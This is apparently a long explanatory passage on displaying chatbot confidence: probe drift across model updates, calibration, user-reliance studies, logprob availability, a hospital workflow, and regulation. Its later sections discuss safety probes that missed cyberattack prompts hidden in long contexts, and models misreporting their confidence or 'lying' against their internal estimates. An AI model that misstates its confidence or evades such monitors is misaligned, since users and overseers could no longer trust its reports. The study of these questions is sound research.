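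Training probes on several earlier model versions instead of one raised AUROC for Marin from 0.642 to 0.806 on the TriviaQA contrast set but made little difference for the other two models. Retraining on the later versions helped mainly on the kind of question used in training, and nearly all of that advantage disappeared when the researchers moved from trivia to biomedical questions.

The direction of the update matters too. For Olmo 3 7B, an estimator trained when the model was 10% of the way through its initial training still had an AUROC of 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of one trained on the finished model. But the estimator trained on the finished model had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the early one. The researchers suggest that features which appear early tend to stay, while an estimator trained late can rely on features the early model lacked. If the same holds for product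 updates, a company that withdraws a faulty release and restores the old model should restore the old estimator too.

An outside model that judges answers from their text, like the one Xiao and colleagues trained, doesn't depend on activations, so changes to them can't make it outdated in the same way. But it can still fall behind the model it judges. Their predictor nearly matched the retrained estimator on Olmo 3 7B's contrast sets but did much worse on those of the two larger models, and it was less often able to answer those questions correctly itself.

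Linear probes can fail much faster than these estimators. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The information was still in the activations, and a map fitted without labels restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotating the activations back recovered only about half of what the probes had lost. Dingeto worked with very small models and artificial text, and a large model may change much less in 1,500 steps. But a company that trains its chatbot continuously still needs to check its probe between numbered releases.

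### Token probabilities need the same care

A company could avoid probes and display the probability that the model gives to its answer. This requires no separate weights that an update could make outdated, but updates also change the scale of the probability. Kadavath and colleagues noticed earlier that post-training made a model's probabilities look miscalibrated. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by comparing models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training.

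Luo and colleagues read off the answer each model favored at every layer. When the two versions ended with the same answer, they had reached it in nearly the same way, but the post-trained version gave it a higher probability without having better grounds for it. The researchers call this confidence drift. When the versions disagreed, their predictions diverged sharply at one of the middle layers.

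Without correction, the post-trained models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.167 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.238 for Gemma 3 27B. Temperature scaling on labelled answers cut this to 0.015 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen. Luo and colleagues also found a temperature without labels by using the model from before post-training as a guide, which gave 0.029 for Llama, 0.024 for Qwen and 0.052 for Gemma. That method needs access to the earlier model and assumes it was well calibrated. With either method, a temperature fitted to one version may be wrong for the next.

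### Rechecking at every update

A company that displays an internal estimate should recheck and rescale it every time the model changes, using a few hundred labelled answers from the new model. If the AUROC has not dropped, refitting the two constants of Platt scaling should be enough. If it has, the company needs to realign the probe or train a new one, and then rescale the resulting estimate.

A modest sample can reveal a serious problem. Suppose 100 of the marked answers have scores near 88%, but only 73 are right. The standard error on that 73% is about 4 points, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. A 5-point gap could easily be chance, and a company would need several times as many answers to detect one. The marked questions should include some that the old and new versions answer differently, to test whether the score changed along with the model's knowledge.

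A compressed model probably needs only a brief check. For other updates, unlabelled questions can provide an early warning. Shire and Kim compared the average and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts before and after each update. The comparison flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. With a correctness probe, such a warning would show that the scores had changed, but the company would still need marked answers to find out whether the accuracy of the model's answers had changed to match.

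Until those marks are in, the company should take the percentage off the screen. It could still use the scores to decide which answers a pharmacist checks first, since the ranking is more likely to have stayed accurate. It should replace any fixed cutoff, such as 70%, with a fixed share of answers, such as the lowest-scoring tenth, because a shift in all the scores doesn't change which answers are in that tenth.

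## What people do with a displayed confidence score

A confidence percentage can stay accurate through every update and still help nobody. The woman who sees "55%" beside the firm yes might trust the chatbot less but take the painkiller anyway, or she might refuse a tablet that would have been safe. Many studies measure only how much people say they trust the system. To learn whether a display works, researchers also have to measure how often people follow the system's advice and whether their decisions improve.

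*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A display that only makes people more cautious reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so their decisions may be no better overall.

### What readers believe without a score

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence with readers' confidence in its answers. People read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, with no confidence score, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers computed the model's internal confidence from token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for trivia. They chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the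 three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) got only 50 to 63% of them right.

Readers consistently overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers' judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less reliably than the model's internal confidence did.

In a second experiment, the models wrote each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates moved closer to the model's, and they got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An internal estimate can therefore help readers without being shown as a number. But the 301 participants were mostly judging answers to quiz questions, and none had to act on medical advice.

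People who have to answer seem to rely heavily on whatever an AI tells them, and a displayed confidence score has to overcome that habit. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. With no reward for accuracy, people with access to the AI were right 27.5% of the time, about a third as often as people without it. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer better, but it didn't remove the effect.

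### First impressions of a score

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of confidence displays. They interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least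 common ways respondents checked an answer.

In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one question and one reply. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half the design used correct replies and half used wrong ones. The wrong labetalol reply gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one. Beneath the reply, people saw one of these:

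- nothing
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a score of 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, with confident or hedged wording in the reply

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of replies marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The difference between correct and wrong replies was almost the same (3.77 and 3.62). The confidence marking therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was correct, and both effects were small. Plain labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages. People were more skeptical of the medical replies with every type of display.

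The researchers then revealed whether the reply was right, and the differences between displays disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points when people learned that a marked reply was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong replies, trust fell more for replies marked high-confidence (0.57 points) than for those marked low-confidence (0.41), though this may partly be because trust in the high-confidence replies had started higher.

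A patient rarely learns whether the chatbot was right. Even if the painkiller makes her ill, she may not connect that with the chatbot's answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers told psychology students after each conversation whether the assistant had been right, and the students' reliance on good and bad assistants diverged. When the researchers ran the experiment again with new students and no feedback, repeated conversations didn't change how much the students relied on the assistant. First impressions may therefore matter more in a real product than in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where they lasted only until the next screen.

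### Less trust, same behavior

Warren and colleagues asked people what they thought of a reply but didn't ask them to use it. In studies that measured both, people's opinions of a reply and their use of it didn't always change together.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a tool that breaks a model's answer into separate claims and shows which the source papers support, which they don't, and what the answer left out. They had 26 researchers question a model about scientific papers and then edit text it had written, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations. The tool significantly lowered the researchers' trust in the model, but it did not change how confident they were in their edited text or how heavily they edited it, measured by the number of characters changed.

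According to the researchers, participants kept the model's text even when they doubted it because editing is tiring and they had little time. Participants also found the extra information cluttered. With only 26 people, the study could have missed a small change in behavior, and the number of edits doesn't show whether the text got better. Still, a hurried patient on a phone is in a similar position to the participants.

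Some research on warnings doesn't measure behavior. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examined how information about the risks of language models affects people looking for health information. It measured their trust and how sure they felt about when to rely on a model. The researchers note that feeling sure doesn't show whether people's choices were appropriate. They also note that participants read scripted conversations and saw the risk information only once.

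In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned staffing from a forecast were less confident in their decisions when they were shown its uncertainty, and adding the forecast's past performance didn't significantly restore their confidence. But their confidence wasn't significantly related to how well they did the task. What people do with bad advice matters more than how sure they feel, because following it can do harm. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34% on an art task for non-experts, and from 51% to 44% on a professional dermatology task.

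A company that judged its display by a trust survey could easily miss all this. Users might report less trust in low-scoring answers, as the company had hoped, while just as many of them acted on those answers.

### When a score changes decisions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested how people respond to a model's stated confidence, which an internal estimate would replace. People answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and gave the probability that they were right. Some then saw a model's answer, some saw the answer with the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could then revise their responses. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1.

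Seeing the model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Adding the stated confidence brought no significant further gain, but it made people more overconfident. The changes were larger on questions where people had started out less sure than average:

| Change, in percentage points | Answer only | Answer and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, all questions | +4.2 | +7.6 |
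| Accuracy, where people were less sure | +8.6 | +11.9 |
| Overconfidence, where people were less sure | +7.0 | +14.1 |

People had overestimated their own accuracy by only about 4 points before they saw the model's answer, so the stated number nearly tripled their overconfidence. This is a good reason not to show a model's stated confidence uncorrected. It is weaker evidence against showing confidence at all, because these models' stated confidence was far above their accuracy and people seem to have adopted the error. Even Sun and colleagues' "low-confidence" group covered answers with a stated confidence of 80 to 90%, so the study has no data on how people respond to a score like 55%.

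Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, came closer to testing an accurate display. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label matched the accuracy of the advice (high when it was right, low when it was wrong). The label was reversed on seven and medium on five.

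Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched whether the advice was right, and by 2 points when it didn't. People made errors by following wrong advice with a high label. They also rejected right advice, as measured by a ratio that is above 1 when people keep a wrong answer more often than they switch to the right one they were offered. The ratio was 0.54 when right advice had a high label and 6.29 when it had a low one.

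Advice with a calibrated 90% score is wrong one time in ten, and the user then gets wrong advice marked as confident. Fregosi and colleagues instead use "well-calibrated" for labels that match whether the advice is right. Their experiment therefore compares cases where a score separates right from wrong advice with cases where it doesn't. It had no condition without labels, and the puzzles differed between conditions. It does show that people follow a coarse label whether it signals high or low confidence, so a company can expect users to repeat its probe's mistakes.

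In two experiments described in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people disregarded the AI's advice more often when its confidence scores were too low, and this significantly reduced how much the AI improved their accuracy. If an update lowered a probe's scores, users might well disregard good answers too.

### A score needs somewhere to send people

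Even a good score may not improve decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which displayed confidence brought people's trust into line with the AI's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The paper's explanation is that people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when both had the same score.

Simple arithmetic shows a further reason. Signal B, from the start of this discussion, gives a score of 0.9 to 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 0.3 to another 50, 15 of them right. Suppose people follow every answer scored 0.9 and do something else with the rest.

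| What people do with the low-scoring half | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follow the chatbot anyway | 60 |
| Answer by themselves, with 26% accuracy | 58 |
| Answer by themselves, with 50% accuracy | 70 |
| Ask a pharmacist who is always right | 95 |

In a pilot test, people working without help scored 26% on Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles. For them, even a perfectly calibrated confidence score of 30% would be a reason to follow the AI. A low score helps only when the user has a better option than the AI's answer.

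Some people seem to understand this without being told. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) showed people a model's confidence during a test and collected their comments. One wrote that they had "0 confidence in the answer" and "relied on the AI regardless", which is the right policy for someone who would otherwise guess. The woman with the painkiller shouldn't guess, so if the company shows her 55%, it should put a way to reach a pharmacist next to the score.

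People who are learning a skill may need a different display. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They first got the right answers as feedback, then saw an AI's prediction after each judgment, and finally judged alone. The AI was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for that accuracy. Another saw the same probabilities rescaled to be well calibrated, which put most of them close to 0 or 100%. A third saw only the AI's verdicts.

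When they worked alone afterward, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated, with its ECE down by 0.046. All three groups got slightly better at classifying cells, by similar amounts. Novices start out overconfident, and seeing near-certain predictions, however accurate, did not correct that. A tool for pharmacy students might therefore work better with lower confidence scores than one for patients, who need to know how far to trust the answer they are given.

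### Percentages, labels, highlights and hedges

Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages as more exact. But in the experiment, percentages produced the least trust, and it isn't clear that people use the extra precision well. Participants in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* made up their own cutoffs. One became very skeptical below 50%, another looked into the question independently below 45%, and a third felt comfortable with anything above 40%. All three would have accepted the painkiller answer at 55%.

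A middling number may even reassure people. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites an experiment in which people relied on an AI more when shown any accuracy figure for it, even 50% on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. That figure described the AI's overall accuracy, and a score for a single answer might work differently, but a company can't assume that users will take "55%" as a warning.

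Coarse labels avoid some of this. Fregosi and colleagues chose them because researchers disagree about how to interpret percentages, with 75% counting as high confidence in some studies and medium in others. Labels are also easier to keep accurate after a model update, since small shifts in the score leave most of them unchanged. But users can't tell a score of 5% from one of 55% if both are labeled "low", and the company decides which scores count as "low".

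Highlighting shows where the doubt lies in a long reply, and one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested it unprompted. The results so far are mixed. According to Warren and colleagues' survey of earlier work, highlighting uncertain parts of a reply reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared highlighting with a written disclaimer and with replies that withheld the direct answer. In one comparison, only the disclaimer made people's confidence rise less when they had wrongly followed the model than when they had rightly relied on it. The researchers warn that lowering people's confidence in a model can make them worse at judging when they relied on it correctly. They suggest also marking in green the passages where the model's confidence is highest.

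Hedged wording works well when the hedges are in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read an AI's replies in a task where it had to place things according to a helper's descriptions. They rated from 0 to 100 how confident the AI seemed and how likely each placement was to be correct. The last column of the table is the average rating for correct placements minus the average for wrong ones, so zero means the reply didn't help readers tell them apart.

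| Reply | Apparent confidence | Rated likelihood of being correct | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| Describes what the AI did | 85.7 | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| Hedged by the model itself | 56.6 | 61.5 | 8.8 |

The two kinds of hedged reply sounded about equally unsure, but the model's own hedges were much less useful. A reply that only described what the AI had done helped readers more than those hedges did, and sounded as confident as the generic reply. The researchers treat the self-hedged version as the one a product could deploy, so 8.8 is the more realistic figure. Before training its chatbot to hedge, a company would want to know whether a reliable internal estimate could bring that figure closer to 27.7.

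A product might also explain its uncertainty, since a number alone doesn't give the reason for it. In one experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, 208 people received an AI's fact-checking advice with an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The explanations did not affect how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. The AI's certainty did, and it had a larger effect than whether the advice was correct.

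This evidence doesn't identify one best format. For a single factual answer, a coarse label with a suggested next step looks safest, because people readily act on labels and tend to invent their own meanings for percentages. For an answer of several paragraphs about drugs, wording that changes with the model's internal estimate has better support than a single score at the bottom, but most of that support comes from experiments on what people believe.

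### A firm yes beside a low score

If the company replaces the model's "I'm 90% sure" with 55% and leaves the rest of the reply alone, the woman reads a firm yes and a number that contradicts it. No published experiment seems to have tested how people resolve this conflict when making a decision. Zhang and colleagues compared 30 models without involving human participants. They advise developers to detect such mismatches and to validate any confidence score for the specific task before showing it.

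Warren and colleagues came closest to testing whether a low confidence score has a different effect when the text sounds certain. Some of their participants read the labetalol dose in unhedged sentences with "30%" underneath, while others read a reply that said its sources disagreed. The low marking's effect on perceived accuracy did not detectably differ between the two replies. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to add a score without changing the text, but both effects were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference between them. Replies marked as low confidence still averaged 3.62 out of 5 for perceived accuracy, so people apparently judged mostly by the reply itself.

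A confidence score shown as a small grey percentage has to compete with the style of the text, which also affects how much people trust a chatbot. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong.

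In a direct test, researchers would collect real chatbot answers and their probe scores, and have pharmacists mark each answer right or wrong. They would then independently vary whether they keep the firm wording or rewrite it to match the score, and whether they show the score. The four resulting groups correspond to choices a company has. The rewritten answers would have to be as long as the originals, since Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises users' confidence.

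Participants would need to choose between acting on the answer, searching, and paying a small fee to ask a pharmacist, and their reward would depend on the outcome. The researchers would count how many people followed wrong answers and how many rejected right ones, then ask what they thought the number meant. They should not tell participants which answers were right until the end. If each person saw one wrong answer, detecting a fall from 30% to 25% in the share who follow it would take about 1,250 people per group, or 5,000 in all, slightly fewer than Warren and colleagues recruited.

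## Who can compute the estimate, and what it takes to maintain

Most companies that build on someone else's chatbot can't compute a probe's score, because a probe reads the model's activations and chatbot services don't return them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can probe their own models. Anyone else needs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and a way to host it. A hospital or law firm that sends questions to GPT-6 or Claude gets only the reply, plus token probabilities if the service returns them.

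### Which services return token probabilities

As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove any request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a company that turns reasoning off gets a score for an answer the model might not have given with reasoning on. The guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 models.

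Developers also had trouble getting token probabilities from earlier models when reasoning was off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, requests to GPT-5.2 for the probabilities of two or more alternative tokens returned server errors. The developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted a cheap confidence signal for classification labels but got an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format.

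Google promoted token probabilities for Gemini but later stopped returning them for Gemini 3 models. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* then found that requests to Gemini 3 models failed, although the same requests had worked until that day. Another user of Google's forum, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The reply was that the service was working as intended and no longer returned the probabilities for Gemini 3 models. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns them, because Google Cloud's migration guide, as of 5 December 2026, doesn't mention them.

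Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. On 24 November 2026, the interface ignored requests for token probabilities and always returned the field for them empty.

| How a company uses the model | Token probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, through OpenAI | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, through OpenAI | Only with reasoning off | No |
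| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | No |
| Gemini 3 models, through Google | No | No |
| Gemini 4 models, through Google | Unclear | No |
| An open-weight model on the company's own servers | Yes | Yes, with some extra programming |

Losing token probabilities may matter less than it seems for reasoning models, since Kumaran and others found them a poor guide after a long chain of thought. Developers can still check how consistent sampled answers are everywhere, but they pay full price for each sample. Anthropic's compatible interface returns exactly one answer per request, and Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove the setting that asks for several, so ten samples take ten requests.

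A company that can see only the model's text can also rescale the confidence the model states, or have a second model judge the reply. Or it could run the closed model's reply through a small open-weight model and probe the small model's activations. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text written by other models, so this might catch invented names, dates and doses, though the score wouldn't measure the chatbot's own confidence.

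None of these methods protects a company from model changes it didn't ask for. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October it has automatically sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hospital that rescaled the older model's stated confidence in September would now be applying that scale to a different model. Hosting an open-weight model avoids this because the hospital decides when to update, but it then can't use the leading closed models and has to run its own servers.

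### Probes already in production

Developers run probes on live products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on versions of Gemini that the public uses. The probes compute a score from the model's activations on the user's prompt, and a score above a threshold can trigger a safeguard. They don't estimate whether Gemini's answer is right, and users never see the scores. Anthropic's production monitors also check for unwanted behavior.

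No maker of a consumer chatbot or a professional AI tool appears to have announced a product that shows users a factual confidence score read from activations. The Google work is still the best public account of what it takes to make a probe reliable enough for a product, and its results for simple designs are discouraging. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens with an attack hidden among pages of program code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks. In such an average, 50 harmful tokens out of a million count for only 0.005% of the total.

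Taking the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, because longer texts are more likely to contain a stray high score. One such design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers selected a design that averages scores over a sliding window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

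A company building a confidence probe for long replies would face the same choice between averaging the scores across a reply and using the score of its most doubtful passage. An average could hide one wrong dose in five otherwise correct paragraphs. The lowest score would tend to fall as replies got longer, so the company would have to check calibration separately for short and long replies.

### Labels, units and running costs

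For most teams, labelling answers will cost more than the computing. The probe studies typically used between about 2,000 and 12,000 labelled answers, and most marked them with an answer key or another language model. A company in a specialized field needs experts to do the marking. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity specialists curate and label their short attack prompts, along with harmless requests that look like attacks. At three minutes each, marking 6,000 answers takes 300 hours.

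Before anyone marks answers as right or wrong, the team has to decide whether to score whole replies, claims or words. Marking whole replies takes the least work. But if a reply contains eight claims, each 97% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole reply is right is 0.97⁸, or 78%. Its score would look worrying even though every claim was fairly reliable. Scoring each claim avoids this, but somebody has to split the replies into claims and check them all. Word-by-word scores, as in Obeso and colleagues' highlighting, need the same checks plus a record of which words express each claim. For a medical chatbot, a reasonable compromise is to score only the claim that answers the question, such as whether two drugs are safe together.

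Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, make this harder. An agent that takes 30 steps, each 98% likely to be right, makes no mistakes only 55% of the time, again assuming independence. Real agents sometimes correct their errors, so the true figure could be higher. A label on the finished task is easy to collect but doesn't show which step went wrong. A score for each step would be more useful, since the product could pause before an irreversible action such as sending a prescription. Probes may also be less accurate when evidence builds up gradually. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of attacks in short prompts but 26% of those that unfolded over several conversation turns.

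A 14-billion-parameter model does roughly 14 billion multiplications for each token, and a linear probe that reads about 5,000 activations adds only 5,000 more. Taking ten samples multiplies the total computation by about ten. Kramár and colleagues estimated that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the monitor. They also combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was extreme and sending the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

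### From labels to display in a clinical tool

Suppose a hospital hosts an open-weight model for a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines, including the one about the painkiller. The numbers below are invented but in line with the studies described so far.

The team collects 6,000 real questions in the patients' own wording, removes personal details and runs each one through the chatbot with the product's prompt. A pharmacist marks whether the claim that answers the question is right or wrong. A second pharmacist spends another 30 hours marking 600 of the same answers to show how often experts disagree. The team uses 4,000 answers to train the probe, 1,000 to rescale it and 1,000 for the final test, keeping near-identical questions in the same group.

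The team first computes the AUROC of the probe and of the model's stated confidence on the 1,000 test answers. With 200 wrong answers among them, each figure is uncertain by about 0.03 either way. A lead of 0.10 would justify the probe, but if the lead is only 0.01, the hospital should rescale the stated confidence instead and avoid the work of maintaining a probe.

Say the probe wins clearly. The team sorts the test answers into three bands:

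| Probe's estimate | Answers | Right | Wrong | What the patient sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 550 | 520 | 30 | The answer, with its sources |
| 70% to 90% | 250 | 200 | 50 | A hedged answer and a link to the drug's leaflet |
| Below 70% | 200 | 80 | 120 | A note that a pharmacist will reply |

The patient never sees the percentage. The painkiller question, at 55%, goes to a pharmacist, and the woman never reads the firm yes.

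With 500 questions a day, 100 fall in the lowest band and go to the pharmacists, which is about five hours of work. These include 60 of the day's 100 wrong answers. Another 25 wrong answers reach patients with a hedge, and 15 reach them looking fully confident. Calibration statistics can't determine whether 15 a day is acceptable, because that is a clinical judgment. If 15 is too many, the hospital can raise the top threshold and pay for more pharmacist time.

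From the first day, the team should have pharmacists mark 50 answers a week chosen at random from all three bands, which takes two and a half hours. Pharmacists will already be marking the low-scoring answers they receive, but those marks alone would never reveal a wrong answer that scored high. The team should also repeat the final test whenever it rewrites the prompt or changes the documents the chatbot can search, because both alter the activations. If it switches models, it will also need new marks. Hospitals that use a closed model have similar work to do, since Google Cloud advises customers to repeat their evaluations with each new Gemini version and to get approval from their risk and compliance teams early, particularly in healthcare.

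### What the law requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act that apply to "high-risk" systems are relevant to confidence estimates. Article 15 requires a system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and requires the provider to declare its accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organization that uses it (here the hospital), to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Neither article gives the patient a right to a confidence score.

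Neither article mentions a confidence score for individual answers. A provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy with one figure for the whole system, such as 80% of answers right. But if the product displays a score, that score is part of the output, so the instructions would presumably have to explain what it means and how to use it. The duty to stay accurate also gives the provider a legal reason to recheck the score after updates. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people supervising a system be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A displayed score of 95% would encourage that tendency if answers with that score were right less often.

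These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A general chatbot usually falls into neither group, even if someone asks it about painkillers.

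The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers report how well a device performs, including for different groups of patients, and explain its limitations to users. FDA guidance isn't binding, so it can't require anyone to display a confidence score. Under separate FDA guidance, a maker can have a plan for changes to an AI device authorized in advance, and that plan might cover routine rescaling of the score.

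Some software that supports health professionals is exempt from device regulation if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A figure of "55%" alone wouldn't help a doctor do that, but the sources behind the answer might. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, so the hospital's chatbot wouldn't qualify.

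## Does replacing the model's words hide its dishonesty?

When the hospital's software holds back the firm yes and passes the painkiller question to a pharmacist, the patient is safer but the chatbot hasn't changed. It would write the same yes tomorrow. A critic can therefore accept that internal estimates are more accurate than stated confidence and still object to replacing one with the other. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in an answer while its internals support only 60%. The critic argues:

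1. The model is misreporting itself.
2. Showing 60% protects the user but leaves the model as it was.
3. Users no longer catch the model being wrong at 95%, so they stop complaining, and the company has less reason to repair it.
4. The score covers only the answer. The model's reasons, its sources and its account of what it checked still come from a model that misreports itself.

Nobody disputes that a display leaves the model unchanged. The rest of the argument needs testing, starting with the charge of misreporting.

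### Mistakes, overconfidence and lies

Suppose the chatbot's yes about the painkiller is wrong. The same stated 95% could have very different causes:

| What went wrong | Internal estimate that yes is right | Stated confidence | Shown after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: the model learned something false | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Badly expressed uncertainty | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Lie: the internals point to no, but the model writes yes | 5% | 95% | 5% |

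Replacing the model's stated confidence with an estimate read from its internals doesn't help with an honest mistake, because the estimate is as wrong as the words. It would help most with a lie, if the probe gave lies low scores. Only the lie is dishonest in the everyday sense, but anyone who thinks honesty includes expressing uncertainty accurately would also object to an overconfident answer.

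Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made an early attempt to sort such disagreements. Some researchers had concluded that models "lie", because probes sometimes favored the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. Liu and colleagues compared linear probes with the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models far weaker than today's, on three sets of questions. They divided both confidence scales into thirds and named three patterns:

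- Confabulation: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- "Deception": the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.

They put "deception" in quotation marks because human deception involves having an idea of what the listener believes, which they didn't think these models had. Confident contradictions were rare on two of the question sets and more common on the third, where the probe also made more errors.

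Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. Averaging in the model's answers wouldn't have helped if they had simply concealed a truth that the probe detected. Unlike the model, the probe had also been trained on labelled examples. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three sets.

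These results are too old to show how often today's models deceive, but the categories are still useful. By Liu and colleagues' definitions, the critic's example isn't "deception", because a probe reading of 60% counts as uncertain. So does the 55% reading in the painkiller example. A company that logs stated confidence and probe readings could count the answers where the first is above two-thirds and the second is below one-third. Those are the answers worth investigating as possible lies.

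### Is the estimate what the model believes?

A 35-point gap is a misreport only if 60% is the model's own view of the odds. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with a man who forecasts stock prices using only his uncle's advice. The uncle is always wrong, so the man learns to reverse the advice. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what the uncle thinks.

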